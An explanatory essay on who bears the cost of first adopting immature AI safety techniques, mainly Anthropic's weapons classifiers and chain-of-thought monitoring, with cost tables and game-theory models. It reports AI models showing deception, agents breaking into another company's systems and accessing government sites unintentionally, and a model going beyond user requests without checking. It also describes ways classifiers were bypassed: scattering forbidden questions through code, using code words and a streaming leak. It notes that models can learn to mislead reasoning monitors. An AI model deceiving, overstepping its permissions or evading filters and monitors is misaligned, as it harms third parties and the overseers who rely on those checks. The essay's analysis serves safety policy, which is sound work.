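# Who pays for being first to adopt an immature AI safety technique

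## What being first to adopt a safety technique involves

The frontier labs, which are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the few other companies that train the most capable AI models, also develop new ways to oversee, test and contain those models. A new safety technique usually costs the most, and works the least reliably, for the first lab to use it in earnest. Later adopters get a cheaper, more reliable version, and the public gets part of the protection no matter which lab paid for it. By default the first lab bears the early cost, so every lab has a reason to wait.

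Anthropic's filter against biological weapons is a typical case. Since mid-2025 the company has run a classifier, a smaller AI system that watches the main model's traffic and blocks answers that could help someone make such a weapon. The filter has to check harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, so Anthropic pays to run it on all of them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says this accounts for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. Some competitors have built similar filters, he writes, but others have not, and nothing requires a company to keep one. A lab that switched its filter off would save the money. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by dropping the filter but all of them are worse off if they all do. His own company pays for a filter, so he would gain if its rivals had to pay too.

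Outsiders can't easily tell which rivals lack a weapons classifier. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for safety as a whole. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026 and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests in private, and testing a model is not the same as running a filter on it. Both findings are consistent with Amodei's account of uneven effort, but neither shows which companies lack a classifier.

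### What makes a technique immature

A safety technique is immature while its reliability is uncertain, its users are still finding its faults, and its cost is likely to fall with use. Anthropic's classifiers illustrate this.

The reliability of Anthropic's first generation of classifiers was uncertain because nobody knew which attacks would get through. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested these classifiers and found two ways around them. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through computer code and have the model put them back together. An attacker could also get the model to answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that a filter reading only the answer did not flag it. Testers found four attacks that worked on every target question, after an average of 27 hours of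 effort.

Being first also involves dealing with false positives, the harmless requests that a safety system blocks by mistake. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives, but waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic's staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules for what to allow, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the system. The number of diverted biology questions fell by about 85%, but professional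 work in virology, toxicology and drug development stayed blocked.

Immature techniques also tend to lack an agreed test. In July 2025, the *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the labs support, noted that the labs' safety frameworks listed general safeguards without specifying which ones suited biological risks. Shared tests are only now appearing. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on December 1, 2026, introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Until buyers and regulators accept such a measure, a first adopter has trouble proving that its expensive filter works better than a rival's cheap one.

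The extra computing a safety technique needs can fall quickly. The first classifiers added 23.7% to the computing a model needed, and their successors add roughly 1% on one model's traffic, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

### Research and adoption

A technique can work in research and still be impractical in a product. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a model protected by a prototype of Anthropic's filter. They offered up to $15,000 for a method that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had extracted all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service,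 which is too much for a commercial product.

Sharma and colleagues write that a usable safeguard must add little computing and little delay, let answers appear on the screen as the model writes them, and rarely interfere with legitimate users. The improved version they built to guard against chemical weapons misuse raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and they judged it practical to deploy. A year later Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first paper, wrote that this refusal rate and the extra computing had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

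Researchers want to know whether a technique can work. A first adopter, meaning the first company to use it in its real products or development, has to run it at full scale, with paying customers and persistent attackers. Some faults lie outside the technique itself. In a 2025 experiment, one tester seemed to have beaten the classifiers completely, until the team traced the leak to the surrounding software, which kept sending text for a moment after the classifier had flagged it.

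### The techniques

Classifiers are one of four techniques used here as examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) assess most of them in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 independent experts. They rate filters on inputs and outputs as very effective against accidents and misuse, though they note that the filters need extra computing and that some attacks still defeat them.

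To monitor written reasoning, a person or another AI system reads the notes that many models produce on the way to an answer and looks for signs of deception or a harmful plan. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model can learn to mislead if its developer trains it to produce innocent-looking notes. So a lab that relies on this monitoring has to accept some limits on how it trains the model, as well as pay for the monitor.

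Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted this arrangement in some form. It requires little computing power, but it takes staff time, the lab gives up some confidentiality, and the evaluators may find something embarrassing.

Stronger security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, makes it harder for a thief to copy the model and strip out its safeguards. Some improvements could come quickly, but Bengio and colleagues expect that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would take years. They also doubt that companies can do all of this alone, because governments hold threat intelligence that companies never see.

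### Words for the costs

A lab pays the *running cost* of a technique, such as Amodei's 5%, for as long as it uses the technique. The *debugging cost* is the one-off expense of finding and fixing a new technique's faults, such as the weeks that Anthropic's staff spent on Fable 5's biology filter. Later adopters largely avoid this expense if they can learn from what the first one did. Cunningham and colleagues publicly described the two attacks and their remedy, so any lab can now read about them for free.

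Once one lab has paid to find a fault and published the fix, other labs don't have to pay to find it again. But each lab still has to pay to run its own filter on its own traffic. A cheaper design lowers that running cost for everyone, and Amodei suggests that companies might share advances of that kind.

*Safety tax*, or alignment tax, is the broader term for all the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make an AI system safer. It includes the running and debugging costs, as well as lost customers and release delays.

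*Free riding* means benefiting from what another company paid for without contributing. A lab free rides when it waits for a competitor to publish its fixes and then copies them. This is often sensible and legal, and it spreads good techniques. It becomes a problem when so many labs plan to wait that nobody goes first.

An *externality* is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. If a lab removes its weapons filter and someone uses the model in an attack, the harm to the victims is an externality. The benefit of keeping the filter is also external, because most of the people it protects have never bought anything from the lab.

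### Who can pay

The lab that adopts the technique is the obvious one to pay, in computing, staff time and lost sales. Its rivals can also pay if they help fund a shared tool, agree to adopt the technique at the same time, or are subject to a mandate, which is a legal duty to use a technique or reach a stated level of safety.

Customers face higher prices or worse service. For example, a medical student whose question about Fable 5's forbidden subject went to a weaker model in July 2026 got worse service because of the filter. Customers can also leave, and the developer then loses revenue. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept interrupting them. This is one person's account,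 and his business benefits when people use several models. Still, Anthropic reduced the interruptions and advertised the change.

Taxpayers contribute when a government funds safety research or has its own institute test models. Insurers pay when harm follows and the lab holds a policy, but they try to recover the money through premiums, so labs and their customers eventually bear much of the cost. A *safe harbor* is a rule that protects a company from some legal penalty or claim if it meets stated conditions. It can shift part of the cost to victims, who may have to bear their own losses if they cannot sue.

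Finally, the burden could fall on the people who would be harmed if nobody adopts the technique. They are easy to overlook because they suffer only if something goes wrong, and nobody knows beforehand who they will be. But declining to choose who pays for adoption leaves them with that risk.

### What the evidence says about leaving it to the labs

Economists call it a market failure when a product's price leaves out part of its cost to society. Bengio and colleagues see the conditions for this in AI, because many of the harms fall on third parties and companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace. Their example is a system that lets someone make fake intimate images of a real person. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

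They argue that competition makes this worse. A company that delays a model for further testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Governments can face the same problem when they see AI as a strategic contest and doubt that other countries will take similar precautions.

Labs do act voluntarily. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 that describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Anthropic also paid for its classifiers though no law required it. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on how effective voluntary measures are over the long term, because most of the frameworks are recent, no standard outside audit exists, and companies report few incidents from which anyone could judge. The one study they describe of earlier voluntary promises found that companies had kept them unevenly. This doesn't prove that voluntary adoption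 fails, but there is no long record of it working yet. The evidence for compulsion is no stronger so far, since Bengio and colleagues consider the new laws on AI transparency too recent to judge.

### The order of the work

The first step in deciding who pays is to add up the running cost and the debugging cost separately. The next is to find out why labs are holding back. Money for better engineering helps a lab that fears false positives, but not one that could afford the filter and won't give its rivals a price advantage.

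The next step is to choose an arrangement. One lab can pay alone, labs can pool their efforts, taxpayers can contribute, all the labs can adopt together, the law can require the technique, or legislators can change who is liable for harm. Last, someone has to check that the labs are still doing what the arrangement pays for, and keep checking after launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows why. It reports repeated tests of models from ten developers on the same biology questions between October 6 and November 5. Most results barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to about 57%.

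## Adding up the cost of adopting early

Anyone deciding who should pay for a safety technique needs to know what it costs, and a single percentage isn't enough. Extra computing appears on a monthly bill, while a delayed release may never appear in the accounts. It helps to estimate each cost separately and then sort them into running costs and debugging costs.

The baseline is the same model handling the same traffic without the technique. A lab that compares its new filter with its old one learns how much it saved by switching, but not what the new filter costs. Once the baseline is set, there are six items to work through.

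| Item | How to measure it | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | Price the computing for a random sample of real traffic, with and without the technique | Running |
| False positives | Run the technique on real traffic without letting it block anything, have people check what it flagged, and multiply the harmless cases by the revenue lost per block | Running, but the early excess is a debugging cost |
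| Lost capability | Give the model the same tasks with and without the technique, using equal computing | Running |
| Delayed release | Multiply the weeks of delay by the extra profit the new model would have earned over the old one | Debugging if the time went on fixing the technique, running if every new model must wait for the same test |
| Staff time | Count the hours, including outside testers' hours, and add prizes and training runs | Mostly debugging, with some running cost for upkeep |
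| Legal exposure | Multiply the chance of a claim by its likely cost, with and without the technique | Running |

The items overlap, so it's easy to count a loss twice. If a chemist cancels her subscription because the filter keeps blocking her, that loss belongs under false positives and shouldn't appear again under lost capability.

### How the classifiers work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers make a good main case because the company has published figures for both a first version and a much cheaper successor. Both versions start with what Anthropic calls a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about which subjects the model may help with. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. A language model writes many sample questions and answers, both allowed and forbidden, software translates and rewords them for variety, and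 Anthropic trains the filter on the results.

The first version had two classifiers, one that checked the user's prompt and one that checked the answer as the main model wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated how likely the whole answer was to turn out harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate crossed a threshold. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers raised the share of machine-generated attacks blocked from 14% to 95% on one test set. But both classifiers were language models, so running them on all the traffic was expensive.

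Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the system in three steps. The first was a single classifier that examines the question and the answer together, which makes answers in code words easier to spot. It roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but used 50% more computing than the original pair of classifiers.

Next they put a cheaper classifier in front of the better one and passed on only the traffic it flagged, about a tenth of the total. This change, more efficient software and newer models together cut the cost of the filter by a factor of 5.4. The cheaper classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost, because it still had to process everything.

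So they replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe. As a model produces text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model would need about 8 billion.

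In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer.

The newer, cheaper system also seems harder to beat. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on it, compared with 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the older system. At the older system's rate, they would have expected to find three or four. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because with numbers this small some of the difference could be luck.

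### The computing bill

The 23.7% figure for the first version is an estimate. Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled requests from Claude.ai, applied a cost per token to the main model and the classifiers, and assumed that engineers had implemented the classifiers efficiently. The classifiers were protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model for its time.

Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% for the 2026 version refers to traffic on Claude Opus 4, a bigger and more expensive model. A filter with the same running cost adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model, so the change of model could explain some of the apparent fall. The relative costs that Cunningham and colleagues published allow a rough check. Their final system used 3.5% of the computing that their version of the older design needed, and 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. The older systems in the two papers weren't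 identical, but the figure of roughly 1% looks sound.

The published 40-fold saving is measured against the single question-and-answer classifier from the first step of the rebuilding, which cost 50% more than the older design. Compared with the older design, the saving is about 29-fold.

Amodei's figure of close to 5%, from January 2026, uses yet another base. It is the filter's share of the total cost of inference, the computing that goes into answering users. The 23.7% for the first version is an addition to what the model costs without a filter, and would be about 19% as a share of the total. Amodei was writing just after the trial of the 1% system ended, so he may have had earlier classifiers in mind, or smaller models, where a filter accounts for a larger share of the cost. He says only that the figure applies to "some models".

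Take a lab that spends $10 billion a year on inference. At 23.7%, the filter costs $2.37 billion a year. At 5% it costs $500 million, and at 1% it costs $100 million. (Strictly, if the $10 billion leaves out the filter, a 5% share of the total comes to $526 million, but "close to 5%" isn't precise enough for that to matter.)

### Requests blocked by mistake

Anthropic describes the change in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The arithmetic is right, but 0.38% and 0.05% measure different things.

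Sharma and colleagues compared how often the model refused in 5,000 random conversations with and without the classifiers. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with them, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic noted at the time that the difference was not statistically significant, so the true increase could have been quite a bit smaller or larger.

The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged during a month of shadow deployment, in which it classified real traffic but its verdicts had no effect on users. In its announcement, Anthropic calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of all queries refused, which would include any real attacks that the system caught. The rules also differed, since the first figure comes from a filter for chemical weapons alone and the second from one that also covers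 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Cunningham and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. Their version of the older design refused 0.073% of queries in production traffic, against 0.050% for the new system, a fall of just under a third. The two intermediate designs refused even fewer, at 0.038% and 0.036%, so the last step reduced computing but slightly increased refusals. They also found that the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did.

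These percentages look tiny until they meet the volume of a popular service.

| Filter | Published rate | Blocked per billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| First version's method with broader rules | 1.74% | 17.4 million |
| First version, chemical weapons only | 0.38% | 3.8 million |
| Older design, as Cunningham and colleagues measured it | 0.073% | 730,000 |
| 2026 version | 0.05% | 500,000 |

The conversion treats every rate as a share of individual requests. That probably overstates the figure in the 0.38% row, because Sharma and colleagues counted whole conversations, which often contain several requests.

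The 1.74% and the 0.38% come from the same paper. Sharma and colleagues got the higher figure when they applied their improved method to the broader rules from their earlier prototype, which made false positives more than four times as common. How much a filter blocks depends on how much it is meant to cover and on its threshold. The team limited the false positives they would accept on several sets of test questions, then picked the thresholds that stopped the most attacks within those limits. A lab can reach almost any refusal rate by moving the threshold, so the rate means little unless the lab also gives the share of attacks caught at the same setting.

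An average also doesn't show which users get blocked. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. Suppose chemistry questions make up 1% of a service's traffic and account for all the blocked requests. If the overall rate is 0.05%, the filter blocks one chemistry question in 20, which is enough to drive a chemist to another company. The revenue lost per block is therefore best measured among the affected users. Fable 5's over-blocking of biology questions was an extreme case of the same problem.

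OpenAI expected something similar in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before it released its GPT-6 Astra model, the company warned that its safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. They could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems. They might also interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially long-running agent tasks. A user of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, might be able to review the action and continue, but for a customer using OpenAI's programming interface, the task would stop. One false positive could then destroy hours of work, so a lab that sells agents should count lost tasks as well as blocked requests.

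OpenAI gave no rates, and most of the public evidence on wrongly blocked users in 2026 consists of companies' admissions and users' complaints. This evidence shows that the problem is real, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether one lab's filter interferes more than another's.

### The one-off work

Debugging costs are harder to find in published work than running costs, but the hours spent on testing give some idea of them. Sharma and colleagues estimate that people spent about 4,700 hours attacking their prototype, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 serious participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four who got past all eight of its questions. The final 2026 system went through about 1,700 more hours of testing.

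That makes about 10,000 hours, worth $1 million at an assumed $100 an hour. Anthropic's own staff surely cost more. About 40 people signed the first paper and 29 signed the second, though many contributed only part of their time. If the work took the equivalent of 20 people for a year, at $1 million each including computing, then the debugging cost was around $20 million.

For the lab that spends $10 billion a year on inference, the $20 million debugging cost is a fifth of what the cheap version costs to run each year. For a smaller company that spends $100 million a year on inference, running the filter costs $1 million a year and debugging it costs 20 times that. The staffing figures are guesses, but the contrast would hold even if they were far off. Published fixes and shared tools would save the small company most of its cost. They would save the large lab a much smaller share, unless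 they also made the filter cheaper to run.

Some staff work continues after launch. Amodei writes that Anthropic regularly upgrades its classifiers, and attackers give it good reason to. A budget that ends at the launch date will leave out this ongoing cost.

### The monitorability tax

A classifier runs alongside the main model without changing it. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can cost more, because the lab may want to run a different model instead.

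OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behavior, such as whether it cheated on a task. OpenAI's researchers trained a family of models, using about 100 times as much computing for the initial training of the largest as for the smallest. They gave all the models the same further training in mathematics, science and coding, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, letting it write more or less before answering. They then compared models that scored equally well on standard tests of capability.

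A small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a large model that reasoned briefly. This may be because a large model does more computing for each token, so it can work out more of the answer without writing it down. But the small model has to write much more text to reach the same score, which takes more computing overall. OpenAI calls this extra computing a monitorability tax.

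OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. A lab with spare computing power could instead let the large model reason for longer, which would usually produce somewhat better answers. Choosing the small model gives up that improvement in exchange for reasoning that is much easier to check. OpenAI describes the loss as small. It plots the trade-off as a set of curves and gives no single rate, because the rate depends on which models and effort levels a lab compares.

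A lab therefore has to work out its own tax. It picks the test score its product needs, finds the cheapest setting at which each model reaches that score, and multiplies the cost per token by the number of tokens. In an invented example, the small model costs a quarter as much per token but generates six times as many tokens, so the computing bill is one and a half times as large. If a lab with a $10 billion annual inference bill paid that rate on all its traffic, the tax would be $5 billion a year, twice the cost of the early classifiers.

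Few labs would pay that much for all their work, but a lab can use the small model only for risky work, such as agents with access to important systems. OpenAI also tried asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, and found that the extra reasoning made its behavior easier to monitor, though it calls these results preliminary. A lab would pay for the follow-up questions only when it wanted to examine a response more closely.

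OpenAI trained each model in the experiment only once, and a medium-sized model didn't fit the trend. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, so the trade-off might be better or worse in other areas. The researchers also left out waiting time, which customers notice when a model takes several times as long to write its reasoning.

The tax is a running cost, so every lab that chooses the small model pays it, however late it adopts.

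### What a delayed release costs

OpenAI's trouble with its Astra models in 2026 shows how safety work can delay a release. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company had paused parts of its work on Astra, and suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model over cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI later said that some of its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. It stopped certain training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring of its training systems, and held back one large training run until August 28.

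OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the newer model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model fell short in how it told users about its work. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that the company's researchers raised during testing.

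OpenAI hasn't put a dollar figure on this loss. It is smaller than the revenue the new model would have brought in, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and many customers who would have switched kept paying for it. OpenAI lost the difference between the two models' revenue while the new one was unavailable, plus the revenue from any customers who left for good.

Suppose a new model would add $50 million a week to the imaginary lab's profit. A six-week delay would then cost $300 million, three times what the lab pays to run the 1% filter for a year. A technique that needs hardly any computing can therefore still be the most expensive one a lab adopts if it delays a release.

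The two-week pause was mostly a one-time delay for debugging, because OpenAI doesn't have to build the same protections again for each model. But each model of this class must now pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff can use it internally. Early in September the company described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model so far. In one test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems, Astra made no attempts, while an older model running without its usual safeguards tried in 56% of cases. Within the month, the next version failed to meet the company's standard. A good result for one model evidently doesn't carry over to its successor, so a lab should budget for testing and some delays with every release.

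### When the test is wrong

If an alignment test fails a sound model, the lab loses weeks of sales and its customers wait for a product that would have served them well. The lab may also pay for a test that passes a faulty model, and then release that model anyway, probably with more confidence than it had before the test.

An invented example shows how the two errors add up. Suppose a lab tests 100 models over the years and 10 of them have a serious fault. The test catches eight of the 10 but does nothing to prevent harm from the other two. It also wrongly fails 18 of the 90 sound models, so the lab delays 26 models, fewer than a third of which have a serious fault. At $300 million per delay, the total is $7.8 billion, of which $5.4 billion is spent delaying sound models. If every delay leads to a fix, the policy is worth its cost as long as the eight faulty models it catches would have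 done more than $975 million in harm each, on average.

$975 million is a lot for an ordinary software fault but very little for a major attack on a power grid. Whether the lab should act on the test therefore depends much more on what the fault could lead to than on whether the test is usually right. But the lab pays for the delay, while much of the harm would fall on other people, so a lab that counts only its own losses will want stronger evidence before it holds a model back.

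Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was never released and there is no record of how it behaves in public use. The worry was plausible. IANS notes that OpenAI had disclosed cases of its agents accessing American and Australian government websites in ways the company hadn't intended, though the reports do not link those cases to the shelved model.

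A lab can track its tests' errors by investigating whether each model that fails has a real fault, and by recording each fault found after release that the test should have caught. After a few releases, these records will show how often the test raises false alarms and how often it misses real faults. Without them, pressure to ship will probably lead the lab to relax its standard after an expensive false alarm, because it can see what the delay cost but not the harm the delay might have prevented.

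### How far to trust the figures

Nearly all these figures come from the labs. Anthropic estimated the cost of its own filter, and OpenAI ran the experiments behind the monitorability tax. Neither company is neutral, because a lab gains from a high estimate if it wants a subsidy or an excuse for not adopting a technique, and from a low one if it is promoting its engineering or asking the government to make its rivals use the technique.

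Outsiders can still ask whether a percentage is a share of the total or an addition to it, which model the lab was protecting, whether a refusal rate counts conversations or single requests, and how many attacks the filter caught at the same setting. Asking these questions reduced Anthropic's 87% drop in refusals to a drop of about a third, while its claim about computing held up well.

Cost estimates also go out of date. Anthropic published the 23.7% figure in early 2025 and the 1% figure about a year later. If the lab with the $10 billion bill had run the first version for that year, it would have paid $2.37 billion. A rival that waited would have paid nothing that year and could then have built the cheaper version from the published design for $100 million a year plus its own engineering. While it waited, its model would have had no such filter, and the public would have borne the risk.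 A rival that expects the next technique to get cheaper as quickly has the same reason to wait.

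## Why each lab waits for another to go first

A lab may wait because it hopes the technique will soon get cheaper, because it fears that rivals without the technique will take its customers, or because it objects to paying for debugging that helps labs that adopt it later. Most of the benefit may also go to outsiders, who pay the lab nothing. These reasons often occur together, and a lab's own explanation is a poor guide to which one matters most, because it sounds better to say the technology isn't ready than to admit that adopting it would lose money.

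### Telling the reasons apart

A lab that fears losing customers will resist a technique most where customers can easily move to a competitor. It should be more willing to use the same technique in a product without close competitors, or on AI agents that only its own staff use. The lab could test its fear most directly by turning the technique on for a random half of its customers and counting how many in each half leave over the next few months. If the two halves leave at the same rate, the technique was not driving customers away.

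If labs are waiting for someone else to debug a technique, they should adopt it soon after somebody publishes the fixes. Anthropic has published the design of its cheaper weapons classifier, so a lab that was waiting only for that work can adopt the classifier once its engineers have fitted it to the lab's own models. A lab that still has no such filter a year later probably has another reason for waiting.

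Waiting for a better version can be sensible. Suppose a filter costs $200 million to debug, and there is an even chance that within a year attackers will find a way around it that nobody can fix. A lab that waits to find out saves $100 million on average, but goes a year without the filter. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". A lab with no competitors would have the same reason to wait. A lab that is really waiting for information should be testing the technique on a small scale and able to name the result that would change its mind.

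Competition can make a lab hurry to release a model while delaying the safety technique that should go with it. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, studies a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In such a race, waiting can lose its option value, which is the benefit of being able to decide later. Tan calculates how much liability a developer would have to bear to restore that value.

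Comparing a lab's record on different techniques can help establish whether it is holding back because outsiders get most of the benefit. Security for model weights protects the lab's own property, while a weapons filter mostly protects other people. A lab that spends freely on security but won't pay a similar amount for a filter is probably considering only its own gains. This explanation is more likely if the filter is mature, the design is free and the lab's main rivals already run one, because those conditions remove the other reasons for waiting.

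### A game with two labs

An invented example shows how these reasons combine. Two similar labs each decide whether to adopt a new technique this year or wait. Adopting brings a lab a private benefit of $300 million, for example because it has fewer incidents to clean up. The technique costs $100 million to run and $200 million to debug. If only one lab adopts, customers worth $150 million in revenue move to the lab that waits.

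| | Rival adopts | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab adopts** | 0 | −150 |
| **Lab waits** | +150 | 0 |

A lab that adopts alone ends up with 300 − 100 − 200 − 150 = −150, and its rival gains 150. If both adopt separately, each pays for its own debugging and no customers move, so each ends up with 300 − 100 − 200 = 0. If neither adopts, each also ends up with 0.

Waiting therefore leaves each lab $150 million better off whatever its rival does, so both labs wait. The table omits the effects on everyone else. Even if the technique would spare outsiders $1 billion of harm, neither lab will use it, because the lab that did would lose $150 million.

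The result changes if the labs look two years ahead. Suppose one lab adopts in the first year and publishes its fixes, so that nobody pays for debugging again. In the second year, adopting is worth 300 − 100, or 200, which is more than the 150 a lab could win by holding out, so both labs use the technique. Over the two years, the first adopter makes 50 and the follower makes 350, while both would have made nothing if neither had adopted.

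Now each lab would rather go first than see nobody go, but it would much rather follow. Game theorists call this situation chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Each lab may delay in the hope that the other will go first, and a government that can tolerate the delay may not have to pay anyone. But the first adopter recovers its money only if the technique is still useful in the second year. If attackers defeat it before then, that lab loses 150.

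### How each arrangement changes the game

The next table covers the one-year game again. Readers can find a lab's better choice by comparing adopting with waiting, first if the rival waits and then if the rival adopts.

| Arrangement | Adopt alone | Both wait | Both adopt | Wait while rival adopts | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −150 | 0 | 0 | +150 | Wait |
| Each lab has paid 100 into a debugging pool | −50 | −100 | +100 | +50 | Adopt |
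| Same pool, but 250 in revenue at stake | −150 | −100 | +100 | +150 | Wait |
| Subsidy of 160 per adopter | +10 | 0 | +160 | +150 | Adopt |
| Safe harbor worth 60 to an adopter | −90 | 0 | +60 | +150 | Wait |
| Liability of 160 for a lab that waits | −150 | −160 | 0 | −10 | Adopt |
| Mandate for both labs | Not allowed | Not allowed | 0 | Not allowed | No choice |

The debugging pool works because each lab has already spent its 100 and can't get it back by waiting. Each lab then compares the 200 it gains from running the technique with the revenue it could win by holding out. It adopts if that revenue is 150 but waits if it is 250, even though the debugging is finished and paid for. So a pool can fail completely when customers care a lot about the difference between a filtered and an unfiltered product.

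The labs still need a reason to pay into the pool, since each would prefer that the other pay for everything. A contract that takes effect only if both sign gives them one, because a lab gets 0 if it refuses and 100 if it signs.

A subsidy has to exceed 150 per adopter, so subsidizing both labs would cost the government more than 300. Paying for the debugging once and giving both labs the result would cost only 200. Each lab would then make more by adopting than by holding out, 50 rather than 0 if its rival held out and 200 rather than 150 if its rival adopted. If the revenue at stake were above 200, the government would also have to pay toward the running cost.

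The safe harbor in the table reduces the lone adopter's loss from 150 to 90, which isn't enough to change its decision. Liability of 160 for a lab that waits has the same effect on the decision as a subsidy of 160, but labs that wait pay for it instead of taxpayers.

If a mandate requires both labs to adopt the technique, each ends up with 0, the same as when neither adopted, while outsiders gain the protection. If the labs also share the debugging, each makes 100, which gives them a reason to support the mandate. But if the mandate binds only one lab, that lab again loses 150 and its rival gains 150.

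The figures are invented, so the thresholds don't apply to any real technique. Anyone applying the game to a real case would need to estimate what the technique is worth to a lab once the debugging is paid for, and how much revenue would move to a lab that doesn't use it. The revenue will be harder for outsiders to estimate, because the best evidence is in the labs' own sales records.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

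Amodei describes the problem with weapons classifiers as both a possible prisoner's dilemma and a "classic negative externalities problem". These two kinds of problem overlap, but they have different solutions.

In the basic two-lab game, the labs gain nothing when both adopt, so it isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma. With the safe harbor, each lab would make 60 if both adopted but could make 150 by holding out, which makes the game a true prisoner's dilemma.

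Amodei's case is about keeping a filter that already works, so debugging hardly matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a filter costs each of two labs $100 million a year to run and prevents $40 million in losses to that lab. Each lab then gains a net $60 million by switching its filter off. But one lab's filter may also protect the other, because an attack using any lab's model could bring harsh new rules for the whole industry. If that protection is worth $80 million, each lab comes out $20 million ahead when both keep their filters and gains nothing when both drop them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both labs would benefit from an enforceable agreement to keep their filters.

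If the protection is worth only $30 million to the other lab, each lab loses $30 million when both keep their filters. Both labs are better off if they both drop the filters, and only the public is worse off. The labs therefore have no reason to agree to keep them, however well they trust each other, so someone outside the industry has to pay or compel them to do it.

Amodei doesn't say how much of the benefit goes to other labs and how much to the public. He thinks voluntary standards and outside evaluations may help, but that the defense may ultimately require government action. That conclusion is right if most of the benefit goes to the public, which seems likely for a filter against biological weapons. He also predicts that companies will drop their classifiers, but gives no example of one that has.

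*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, argues that the race to build superintelligence may be a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone, so each prefers to cooperate if the other will, but not otherwise. If losing control of a superintelligent AI is likely enough and bad enough, a country or company has reason to race only if its rival is racing too.

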